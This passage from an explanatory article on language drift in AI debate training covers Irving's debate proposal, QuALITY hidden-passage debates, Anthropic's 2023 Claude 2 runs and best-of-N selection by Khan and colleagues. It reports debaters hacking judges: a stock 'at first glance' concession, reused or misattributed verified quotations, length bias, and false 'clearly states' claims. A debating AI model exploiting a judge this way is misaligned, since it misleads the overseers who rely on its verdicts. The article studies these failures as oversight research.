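# Language drift in self-play training of language-model debaters

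## Debate training and what language drift means for debaters

Debate, in AI safety research, is a method of training language models on questions that a person cannot easily check. Two copies of a model, called debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or another language model. The judge picks a winner, and training makes arguments like the winner's more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

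A debater produces only text, and training rewards that text for winning. Some text wins because it argues better, but some may win through stock phrases, wording that happens to sway one particular judge, or fluent prose with little content. Language drift is the general problem of a model's language moving, under reward, away from what human readers would write or readily understand.

### The debate game

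In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so raising one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

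Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can now decide, despite knowing none of this at the start. Because the exchange follows a single line of objection and reply, it leaves out nearly everything else relevant to the choice, such as beaches and average temperatures. If both players are strong, that one line is evidence about all the lines they did not play, much as one game between two Go professionals tells an amateur who is better. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching optimal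 debate, whereas a judge who only checks proposed answers reaches the smaller class NP.

The case for debate training depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, then at equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing strategy, both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The proposal acknowledges that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It also discusses the worries that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous and that people may not understand the debates at all. Its example of the second worry is a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, where the judge must check an inference full of unfamiliar terms.

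Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides evenly matched. Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, achieves this with one set of weights that can play both roles, and the opponent improves as the model does. Their experiment used no language. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on debated ones. Because pixels cannot be vague or misleadingly phrased, this result supports the game but has no bearing on wording. The experiment also set a lasting precedent by training the judge in advance and then keeping it fixed. Most later studies with language models likewise use a frozen judge, one that receives no updates while the debaters train.

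### Three ways to make a debater more persuasive

Reinforcement learning is the most direct method. The model writes many speeches, the judge's verdicts determine each one's score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring speeches more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) query a frozen judge eight times on each debate and average the votes. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward.) If six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

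Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of speeches it has written for the same side of the same question. The judge's verdicts determine which speech in each pair is preferred, and training raises the probability of that speech relative to the other. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, use a variant that also accounts for how much better the preferred speech did, based on the judge's stated confidence.

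Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes N candidate speeches, and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model as the scorer, in place of the judge. Best-of-N can only select text that the original model was reasonably likely to write. Reinforcement learning leaves far more room for drift because it can gradually move the model toward text that the original would almost never have produced.

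### What the debaters argue about

Much of the evidence comes from one reading task, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English articles and stories averaging 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To find the difficult questions, the researchers gave some annotators 40 seconds to skim a passage and five more to answer. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of these annotators got wrong but that readers with unlimited time could answer. People who read the whole text answer 89.1% of these questions correctly.

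Debate researchers turned reading comprehension into a test of supervision by hiding the passage from the judge. Two debaters read a story and defend different answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they choose to reveal. The stories are fiction, mostly science fiction, so general knowledge helps the judge little. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran this task with people in every role, many of them from New York University's debate team. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of certified quotations, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time.

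Their comparison condition was consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, wrong half of the time, with no opponent to reply. Judges reached 74% accuracy. Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of tuning chatbots on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful. Arnesen and colleagues add two stronger versions. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's scores for two separate consultants, one on each side. Double consultancy shows the judge both consultants' speeches together, and differs from a full debate only in that neither consultant can see or respond to the other's case.

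In hidden-passage debates, the judge lacks a document rather than reasoning ability, and the rules force one side to defend a falsehood, whereas Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers. Proposer-critic debate changes both conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agrees or disagrees with it. The judge sees the full problem and solution. The matching baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends an answer of its own choosing without a critic. Kenton and colleagues use a similar arrangement for mathematics, but their critic's reward is the share of the votes the proposer fails to get, so a critic that concedes a correct solution gives up reward.

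All of these set-ups use two measurements, win rate and judge accuracy. Win rate is the share of debates that a model wins. Khan and colleagues average it over both assignments of the answers, since some answers are easier to defend, and also convert it into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer, usually in debates between two copies of the same model. Because win rate can be measured without knowing the correct answer, training can keep raising it on questions for which nobody can tell whether the judge is still right.

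### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

The most useful terms for describing drift come from work that predates language-model debaters. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker network to describe one of two pictures so that a listener network could pick it out. Both networks earned reward when the listener chose correctly, and in the main experiments they learned together. A speaker that began with no English and learned from reward alone reached 98% success with its own listener on the harder picture pairs, but human listeners who read its messages scored 50%, which is chance.

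Most of the other speakers started from a model that could already write captions, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that their language drifted in three ways. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. After tuning on reward alone, one speaker described a scene by repeating the word "camping". A general language model gave such messages an average log-probability of −442, compared with about −9 for captions from the model before tuning. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, as when a speaker wrote "tree" for the ground. It is measured by how probable the message is given the picture, or by how many words it shares with human captions.

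Pragmatic drift is a gap between what a human takes a message to mean and what the speaker's training partner takes it to mean. It can occur in perfect English. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this by restricting a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, which guaranteed that its messages were grammatical and true. When the reward also updated both networks' image processing, the trained listener identified the target picture 96% of the time and people 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the listener had somehow learned to connect the sentence with one of them.

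A debater's faults do not fit these categories perfectly, because Lazaridou and colleagues studied one-line captions rather than arguments, but the categories are still useful. Rhetorical tics, such as a fixed opening formula or the same quotation pasted in repeatedly, are structural drift when they break the grammar. When they don't, every sentence is well formed and a fluency score will look good, even though the repetition tires the reader.

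Judge-specific phrasings are pragmatic drift, like the hat example, except that a frozen judge cannot form a private convention with the debater, so training can only find sensitivities the judge already had. Empty persuasion is also pragmatic drift. The text has the form of evidence followed by a conclusion, but a reader who trusts that form learns nothing about the question.

Semantic drift is the hardest kind of drift to identify in a debater. Arnesen and colleagues print a debate between two copies of their fully trained model over why a family in a story is travelling. One copy writes that the missionary purpose is "explicitly stated" and then quotes a character who hopes to have many children. The other writes that the motive of financial gain is "explicitly stated" and quotes a grandfather complaining about his heirs. Neither quotation states the claimed motive, and both copies seem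 to use "explicitly" to mean little more than that a quotation follows. But untrained models also overclaim, and a debater with the wrong answer has to write something untrue, so a single transcript cannot show that training changed the word's meaning.

Researchers do not agree on how broadly to define language drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models whose reward depends only on a correct final answer, and they measure drift as the KL divergence between the model's distribution over text and that of human language. They count cases where a model repeats some token merely because a flawed scorer rewards it as reward hacking, not drift. For debaters, that exclusion would remove most of the interesting cases. It is more useful to define judge hacking as winning through the judge's systematic errors, and drift as a change in the debater's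 language, whether or not the change helps it win. A debater can then hack a judge without drifting, for example by stating a confident falsehood in excellent English.

### Why a debater's language can drift, and why an opponent might stop it

The reward in debate training is the judge's verdict, sometimes with a penalty for length or bad formatting. It has no term for whether a person understood the speech. Two speeches that win equally often earn the same reward, even if a person can follow only one of them. If the obscure one wins slightly more often, training favours it.

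Sullivan and Koller make a stricter version of this point about the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When the reward checks only the answer, that reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from ordinary language without lowering the reward. The same applies to a debater's private notes, which the judge never sees. The judge does read the debater's speeches, and a speech that the judge cannot parse will probably lose. This puts pressure on the wording, but only towards whatever that particular judge responds to. Language-model judges have documented weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues list preferences for certain positions in the transcript, for longer text, and for text resembling the judge's own. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for every debate, so they suggested training models to predict human verdicts. As an inexpensive check, they proposed showing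 the same debate to the model and to a person and comparing the verdicts.

There are two reasons to think an opponent acts as a safeguard. First, Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a baseless assertion stands out more beside a well-evidenced speech. Second, tricks that help both sides equally should cancel out. If repetition sways the judge equally whether the answer is true or false, both copies in self-play learn to repeat themselves, neither gains an edge, and the verdict depends on the remaining differences between the two sides. A consultant has no opponent, so it keeps the whole benefit of the trick. Human experiments by Michael and colleagues also support the case for an opponent. Debaters obscuring the relevant evidence accounted for 52% of judges' errors in consultancy, while in debate the largest share, 46%, came from the honest side missing an argument it could have made, which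 practice should reduce.

Neither part of the case applies well to wording, however. An opponent gains only by attacking what the judge will mark down, so it has no reason to attack a mannerism that tires people but doesn't affect the judge's score. Cancellation also requires both sides to have the same tricks available. In a proposer-critic game, only the critic can exploit a judge's weakness for long or harsh criticism. Kenton and colleagues saw this in preliminary runs without word limits, where the critic's output grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem. They now think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict the players.

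### Signs that separate drift from better arguing

A rising win rate is consistent with both, so the studies rely on other measurements.

1. Judge accuracy falls while win rate rises. This is the plainest sign, and Khan and colleagues saw it when they made consultants more persuasive. It requires questions with known answers. Where most answers are correct, a judge that approves everything looks accurate, and for that reason Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth.

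2. The speeches fail to persuade other judges. The researcher shows the same transcripts to a model that took no part in training. If the gains vanish, the debater probably learned one judge's quirks. If they survive, the argument may be better, or the two judges may share a weakness.

3. The debater repeats itself. One simple count is the share of quoted material in a debater's second speech that already appeared in its first.

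4. The speeches get longer. Model judges tend to favour length, so growth is suspicious, but a longer speech can also hold more substance. Word limits complicate the reading: they remove the symptom, and Kenton and colleagues concede that theirs also keep the critic from explaining itself clearly.

5. The debater invents evidence. In hidden-passage debates a program can compare each quotation with the story. Khan and colleagues mark every quotation as verified or unverified and tell the judge to trust only the verified ones. The check catches fabrication, and it does nothing about a genuine sentence torn from its context.

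6. People understand the text less well. This is the only direct test, and Lazaridou and colleagues applied it when they compared human listeners with trained ones. It is also expensive. The human part of the study by Khan and colleagues took over a thousand hours of annotators' time, and it recorded which answer people chose and how confident they were. A person can pick the right answer from a speech that he or she found tedious or half followed, so even a good score from human judges leaves open how clear the speeches were.

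## Claude 2 debaters trained by reinforcement learning, 2023

In 2023 language models could barely debate a story. When Michael and colleagues asked human judges to rate debaters from 1 to 5 on how well they engaged with the other side's arguments, AI debaters averaged 1.6 and people 2.5. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had also found that their models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a method that avoided these problems by having each side write one long argument, with no rebuttals, and using reinforcement learning to train the writer to win. The short, informal update records an early case of drift and a change to the judge that seemed to stop it.

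### Two arguments and one verdict

The task was hidden-passage QuALITY, reduced to two answers per question, with 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing. A debater built from Claude 2 read the story and wrote an argument for each answer, without seeing one argument while writing the other. Each argument was meant to be a strong opening statement that also answered the most obvious objections in advance. A judge, also built from Claude 2, then read both arguments and chose an answer.

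An opponent provides less protection in this format, because a debater can still make the best case for its own side but cannot point out that the other side has misread a quotation.

The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores a language model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a logit of z_A and answer B a logit of z_B, the argument for A received a reward of z_A − z_B and the argument for B received z_B − z_A. One model wrote both arguments, so the training algorithm applied both rewards to it.

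The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so this reward has no upper limit. Moving the judge from 95% to 99% confidence earns about as much as moving it from 50% to 84%, so a debater that is winning easily still gains by becoming more convincing. The vote-share reward that Kenton and colleagues use cannot exceed 1.

The first runs also included a reward from a preference model, which scores text by how much people would be likely to favour it. This was the only part of the reward that did not come from the judge's verdict. Radhakrishnan judged it unnecessary because further experiments without it gave qualitatively similar results. This suggests that the debater's prose did not deteriorate badly when the judge's verdict was the only reward, at least over runs this short.

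### Checking quotations against the story

A model defending a wrong answer has an incentive to invent quotations from the story, and the judge cannot look them up. Radhakrishnan used the same kind of check as Khan and colleagues. The debater puts each quotation in special tags, and a program searches the story for it and marks it as verified or unverified before the judge reads the argument. The judge is also instructed to treat anything in ordinary quotation marks as unverified.

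The matching was fairly strict, so a small copying error counted the same as a fabrication. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also instructs its judge to accept only direct matches with the article.

Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much a debater could quote and planned to add a penalty if the amount rose, but it stayed roughly constant throughout training. An increase would have been a concern because Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk that covered the same runs, warned that debaters in a long enough debate end up quoting the whole story, which lets the judge read it and ignore the arguments. The constant amount also rules out the simplest explanation for rising win rates, that the debater was showing the judge more of the text. The debater must have been choosing better passages or saying more persuasive things about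 them.

Three debates Radhakrishnan published show how a verified quotation can still mislead. In one, the question is whether a character called Johnny finds an old woman, Mrs. Perkins, amusing. The debater arguing that he does quotes a line in which Johnny laughs and asks why she is going to Earth, and presents it as Johnny's reaction to a trick with family photographs. Two paragraphs later, the same debater presents the same line as Johnny's reaction to a trick she played on some pirates. The program marked the line as verified both times. The opposing debater introduces another verified quotation as a question from Mrs. Perkins, although the speaker addresses "Grandma" and is clearly Johnny answering her.

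The check can also favor the wrong answer. Another question asks where a character called Dan took his companion in a vehicle called the carrier. The correct answer is a prison, and the best evidence is a passage in which the machine passes through a barred door. The program marked that quotation as unverified, but it verified every quotation in the argument for the wrong answer, a time machine factory. A judge that followed its instructions exactly would have discounted the most important evidence for the correct answer.

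### Stronger debaters and a more accurate judge

Radhakrishnan measured persuasiveness by having debaters from different stages of training play each other in a round-robin. Some also used best-of-N, choosing from N candidate arguments the one that made the judge most confident when the opposing argument was a one-line placeholder. Elo rose with training and with larger N, and the gains were cumulative. Bowman put the improvement at about 100 Elo points, so an optimized debater would beat an unoptimized one in about 64% of debates.

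The same judge selected the best candidate and decided the debate, so a higher N was almost certain to help. In reply to a commenter, Radhakrishnan agreed that this result was basically a sanity check. It showed that selection worked as intended and that the placeholder was a reasonable substitute for a real opponent.

The judge also learned during training. The table gives its accuracy on the 500 test questions and that of a "blind" judge, which trained on the same training questions but saw only the question and the two answers.

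| Training step | Judge with both arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve on new questions, so the other judge's gains cannot have come from learning to guess from the questions' wording. The other judge's advantage over the blind judge grew from 5.9 points to 10.7. Its total gain of 4.6 points is modest, equivalent to 23 questions out of 500.

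Each figure in the table pools debates from every version of the debater, so the increase reflects a better judge, not better arguments. To see what better arguments contributed, Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo in debates between equally strong copies. The hope was that accuracy would rise with skill, but Radhakrishnan found no strong effect and thought this probably reflected the limits of current models. Arnesen and colleagues did find a positive link in 2024. Bowman presented the runs as evidence that the system gets better at finding the truth even while the dishonest debater becomes more effective. That is accurate, but based on these results, the improvement came from training the judge.

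Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, because the stronger debater could often win with the wrong answer. The judge from step 50 handled these mismatches notably better than earlier judges, though Radhakrishnan still saw plenty of room for improvement.

### What the arguments looked like

Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and had the impression that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for its answer and the best way to argue for it. Bowman likewise said that the transcripts looked more like sensible debates about real evidence as optimization increased. A commenter asked whether the debater had started to write text that people could not understand but that tricked the judge. Radhakrishnan said it had not, but warned that it might with further training.

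The three published debates come from the strongest debater, the model at step 50 with best-of-16 selection. The six arguments are fluent and easy to follow, but very similar. Five begin with "The passage" and a verb such as "shows" or "indicates". Four use "This shows" to draw a conclusion from a quotation, and all six end by restating the assigned answer. The tone is confident regardless of the evidence. In one argument, the debater writes that the passage "clearly states" that Dan went to the time machine factory, which is false.

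This formula is useful when the evidence is good, because it takes the reader from claim to quotation to inference, but it also makes weak evidence look better than it is. The third debate is about the most "foolproof" way for a president to conduct an affair. Both debaters quote the article's closing judgment that adultery in the White House is "just barely possible in 1996", one to defend a plan involving adjoining hotel rooms and the other to argue that he should get his wife's permission. The sentence doesn't favor either answer. The debater defending the hotel plan, which is the correct answer, also quotes a line praising a strategy that "cuts out the Secret Service". But the same debater had earlier quoted a passage in which Secret Service agents check the woman at the hotel, so the praise probably refers to some other plan.

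These debates cannot show whether training produced this style, because Radhakrishnan published no arguments from step 0 and Claude 2 may well have written this way before training.

The blind reading is better evidence about change, because a preference for later versions could not influence the assessment. It could detect a gross collapse in the language, such as the repeated words that Lazaridou and colleagues saw, but it could miss rarer faults. If a fault appears in none of 30 debates, its true rate could still be as high as about one in ten. Shuffling debates from different versions also makes a stock phrase harder to notice, because it stands out only when the reader sees many arguments by the same version together. The only reader was the researcher who ran the experiment, so there is no second opinion to compare. Even simple ratings at steps 0 and 50 would have helped measure the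 claimed improvement. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues, for example, scored the quality of evidence from 1 to 5, giving AI debaters 2.2 and people 2.5.

The fifty-step run was long enough to show that reinforcement learning can make a debater more persuasive without immediately ruining its prose, but too short to show much about how the prose would eventually read. Training keeps rewarding changes in wording for as long as they can raise the judge's confidence.

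### Training the judge alongside the debater

The clearest drift appeared in initial experiments where the judge was not learning. The debater picked up simple stylistic cues that the judge favoured. When it had to defend a wrong answer, it always opened by conceding that "at first glance" the other answer might seem correct, then claimed that a closer look supported its own. Radhakrishnan described this as a form of reward hacking to watch for in future.

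The opening is good English but contains no information about the story. It may have worked because the judge started out leaning towards the truth. The blind judge, which saw only the question and answers, was right about 67% of the time, so an argument for the wrong answer usually had to overcome a first impression. Conceding that impression and then reversing it may have been an efficient way to do so.

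Radhakrishnan then began to train the judge in parallel with the debater, which still earned its reward from the judge. On a random share of the debates, the judge received the question, the answers and both arguments, and supervised learning adjusted it towards the known correct answer. After this the stock opening was no longer a problem. The opening went with wrong answers, so the judge probably learned from the correct answers to count it against a debater, and training then discouraged the phrase. The only evidence that this worked is a remark in a reply to a comment, with no count of how often the phrase occurred before and after.

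The idea of training both models together came from a research agenda that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted at Anthropic. The agenda prescribes no structure for a debate. Debaters learn what convinces the judge, the judge learns which kinds of argument lead it to the right answer, and the norms of debate emerge from these two processes.

The speaker and listener that Lazaridou and colleagues trained together drifted from English because they shared a reward, and any private code that worked was as good as English. In debate training, the debaters gain only at each other's expense, and the judge improves only by being right. If some phrase became a reliable sign of the true answer, the copy of the model defending the false answer could learn to use it too, and the phrase would stop being informative.

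The labels don't constrain most of the wording, though. A mannerism that both sides share doesn't help the judge tell which answer is correct, so the judge has no reason to penalize it. The repeated "This shows" may be an example. A shorthand that helped the judge find the correct answer could also survive, even if a person could not follow it. According to the slides for Bowman's talk, model judges are likely a good proxy for people during training, but these runs did not test that, because no person judged the debates.

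The agenda also allowed the judge to leave a debate undecided if neither side had made a complete case. Bowman gave the example of a debater who is clear, cooperative and answers every point, but deserves only a 50-50 verdict because the case is incomplete. The rule would deny a reward to polished arguments with too little substance. Radhakrishnan omitted it for simplicity, so the judge always had to pick an answer, although the logit reward would have been very small when the judge was unsure.

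Training on correct answers requires questions whose answers are known. As a next step, Radhakrishnan proposed training both models on such questions, moving to a new task, freezing the judge, and continuing to train the debater. Training against a frozen judge would bring back the condition under which the stock opening appeared. The hope is that a judge with enough experience would remain hard to fool on unfamiliar subjects, but Bowman called this kind of transfer a big open question.

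An audience member at the talk raised the same worry about human judges. One debater is always trying to persuade people of something false, so training might teach it to hide its errors where people don't look. Bowman replied that the method would rely on a small group of heavily trained judges, and that a careful judge who was repeatedly fooled by the same fallacy would probably learn to see through it. He said that "none of this works" if human reasoning has weaknesses that no amount of correction can remove.

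## Choosing the most persuasive argument by best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change a model's weights, so researchers can use it to increase the persuasiveness of even commercial models they can't train. Khan and colleagues applied it to GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and several weaker models on the hidden-passage questions from QuALITY, and tested the results on model and human judges.

### Sampling, scoring and refining an argument

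Debates ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, first private notes and then an argument of 70 to 150 words for the judge. A best-of-16 debater produced each argument in five steps.

1. The model writes the candidates at a raised temperature, a setting that makes its samples more varied. It writes three times as many as it needs, so that a program can discard those outside the word limits.
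2. The program checks each candidate's quotations against the story.
3. Each candidate goes into its own copy of the transcript, with a placeholder in the opponent's turn: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, reads each copy with a prompt much like the judge's. The candidate's score is the logarithm of the probability that GPT-4-Turbo gives to that candidate's side.
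5. The candidate with the highest score enters the real debate.

The placeholder is needed because the real reply does not exist yet when the scorer chooses an argument. It also makes selection favour arguments that look strong beside an empty answer, whether or not they could withstand a good rebuttal.

The scorer could distinguish between similar arguments. In one published pair, both are arguments that the narrator, Corrigan, does not see a man named Gorb as a hero. The scorer gave the first a 99.98% chance of winning and the second 95.4%. The second quotes a line in which Corrigan admits he appreciates Gorb's cleverness, which an opponent could use. The first omits that line, but it presents the words "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" as a sign of a complete lack of faith or admiration, for which a goodbye is weak evidence.

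Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model that can read the story writes several short critiques of a draft argument, a preference model picks the one most likely to help, and the debater rewrites the argument. When given five points of feedback, debaters ignored the word limit to address them all, so the researchers allowed only two. Some debaters mentioned the critique in the argument itself, and those arguing for the wrong answer did so more often. Debaters also conceded more often when they could not act on the feedback. Selection alone worked better, with GPT-4-Turbo using the best of four arguments winning 57% of debates against GPT-4-Turbo revising its argument with the best of 16 critiques.

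### How far selection can move a model's language

Suppose a model has written P arguments and the scorer has ranked them, with rank 1 for the worst and rank P for the best. Best-of-n draws n of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the highest. The chance that it keeps the argument of rank r is

(r/P)^n − ((r−1)/P)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With ten arguments and n = 4, the top argument's chance of being chosen rises from 10% to about 34%, while the fifth-worst argument's chance drops to under 4%. With n = 16, the top argument's chance is 81%.

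A similar calculation gives the KL divergence of the selected arguments from the model's ordinary output, assuming an unlimited supply of arguments and no tied scores. Let u be the share of the model's arguments that score below a given one. In ordinary output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After selection its density is N·u^(N−1), because any of the N draws can be the winner and the other N−1 must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected arguments. Since the average of ln u over those arguments is −1/N,

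KL = ln N + (N−1)·(−1/N) = ln N − (N−1)/N

The formula ln N − (N − 1)/N puts the KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the base policy at about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. Ties between sampled arguments make the true divergence smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound.

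Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N, a shift as large as 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every argument. Selection can multiply the probability of any particular text by at most N, because the text can win only if it appears among the N draws. If a model writes some strange sentence once in 10,000 arguments, best-of-16 will produce it at most 16 times in 10,000.

Selection can therefore only change the frequency of arguments the model already produces, but this can still make verbal tics more common. If a stock phrase appears in 5% of a model's arguments and the scorer always ranks arguments with the phrase above those without it, best-of-16 sampling raises that share to 56%. But the repeated "camping" that Lazaridou and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning was so improbable in ordinary English that no realistic number of samples would include it.

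### Judge accuracy as model debaters became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, with different amounts of selection and refinement, and ranked them by Elo rating in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. To measure the judge's accuracy, they then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, and that advantage grew with its rating. GPT-4-Turbo's rating as a debater levelled off at N = 16.

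The choice of model had the largest effect on persuasiveness, so part of the rise in accuracy comes from better models rather than selection. The tournament also included matches between versions of one model that differed only in N. GPT-4-Turbo scored all the candidates, but Khan and colleagues had two other judges read the same transcripts. The table shows how often the version with the larger N won.

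| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 against a single sample | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against a single sample | 60% | 59% | 55% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 56% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The gains from best-of-N sampling mostly carried over to judges that took no part in the selection, which suggests that the selected arguments were generally stronger. The gains were usually largest with GPT-4-Turbo, probably in part because the selected wording suits that model in particular. Khan and colleagues give this explanation for why Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth under the GPT-4-Turbo judge but seventh and eighth under the other two. However, weaker judges also make more random errors, which would pull all win rates towards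 50% and shrink the measured gains. Choosing the arguments with a different scorer, GPT-4-Base, lowered the GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy.

In consultancy, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, because selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so optimization mostly improves how well they defend false ones. Julian Michael criticized this result in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying the model judge was far too easy to exploit and sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Because half the consultants argued for a wrong answer, such a judge would be right only about half the time whatever they wrote. Michael added that the accuracy gain from debate held up in a later study led by Arnesen, which used a calibrated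 judge.

### Human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their choices. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling served as both debater and consultant.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
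| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

People were better judges than the model in every condition, and debate helped both. With only 47 questions, each of the model judge's figures could easily be off by six points. The human judges were slightly underconfident in debates, while the model judge was overconfident. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the debates and were 94% accurate. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not improve accuracy.

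These results support debate, but they give little evidence of how selection affected human judges. None of the human experiments in the published list compared the same model with and without best-of-N on the same questions. Before the final test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with different models, prompts and amounts of optimization, starting with a version of GPT-4 and no selection. Accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment used different questions, which could hide a small effect, but selection does not seem to have made debates much harder or easier for people to judge.

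In another experiment, people judged debates by two weaker debaters: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, which the model judges rated at 79 Elo, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16, rated −60. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141. As expected from the ratings, people were less accurate with both weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two, despite the 139-point gap between their ratings. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models differ in what persuades them. A model judge's rating is therefore an uncertain guide to how well an argument works on a person.

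The researchers also read every transcript that a person misjudged. In 67% of these debates, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly, often passing over a line that would have settled the question or repeating one it had already used. The judge had been inattentive in 25%. Only 9% were hard to follow even for an attentive reader, or about 1% of all debates. The analysis leaves out confusing debates that people still judged correctly. In a survey of 16 judges after the fourth experiment, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

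### What the winning arguments looked like

Stronger debaters quoted more, and for every base model, the versions with selection or refinement used more verified quotations on average than the plain version. Weaker debaters made up more quotations and repeated the same ones more often. Among the stronger debaters, GPT-4-Turbo tended to quote long passages, while Claude 2.1 used more quotations but shorter ones.

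Best-of-N selection could reward verified quotations only because the judge's instructions told the judge to favor them. With their first set of judge prompts, Khan and colleagues found that unverified quotations persuaded the judge as well as verified ones, so selection would have done little to favor real quotations over invented ones. After they rewrote the instructions, marking the correct side's quotations as unverified sharply reduced the judge's accuracy, as it should.

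GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, also favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse. When the researchers asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, Elo rose with the word count. In early experiments, they could not tell whether critique-and-refinement had produced better arguments or only longer ones. A strict word limit solved this problem, so the final results cannot show how much selection would have lengthened the arguments without it. People may share the preference to some degree, since 56% of the human judges surveyed said that longer arguments were easier to judge.

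Prompts determined much of the style. Khan and colleagues instructed the debaters to keep "a scholarly yet assertive tone" and not to end with a summary, which the researchers considered a waste of words. They generated and scored all the candidate arguments, so they could have counted whether the selected ones used particular stock phrases more often than the discarded ones, but no such count has been published.

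Khan and colleagues also ran debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. Judge accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie freely. It was much higher with quotations alone than with both, so adding the debaters' own words, already optimized to persuade, made the judge worse at finding the truth. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read.

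### Debates without a hidden text

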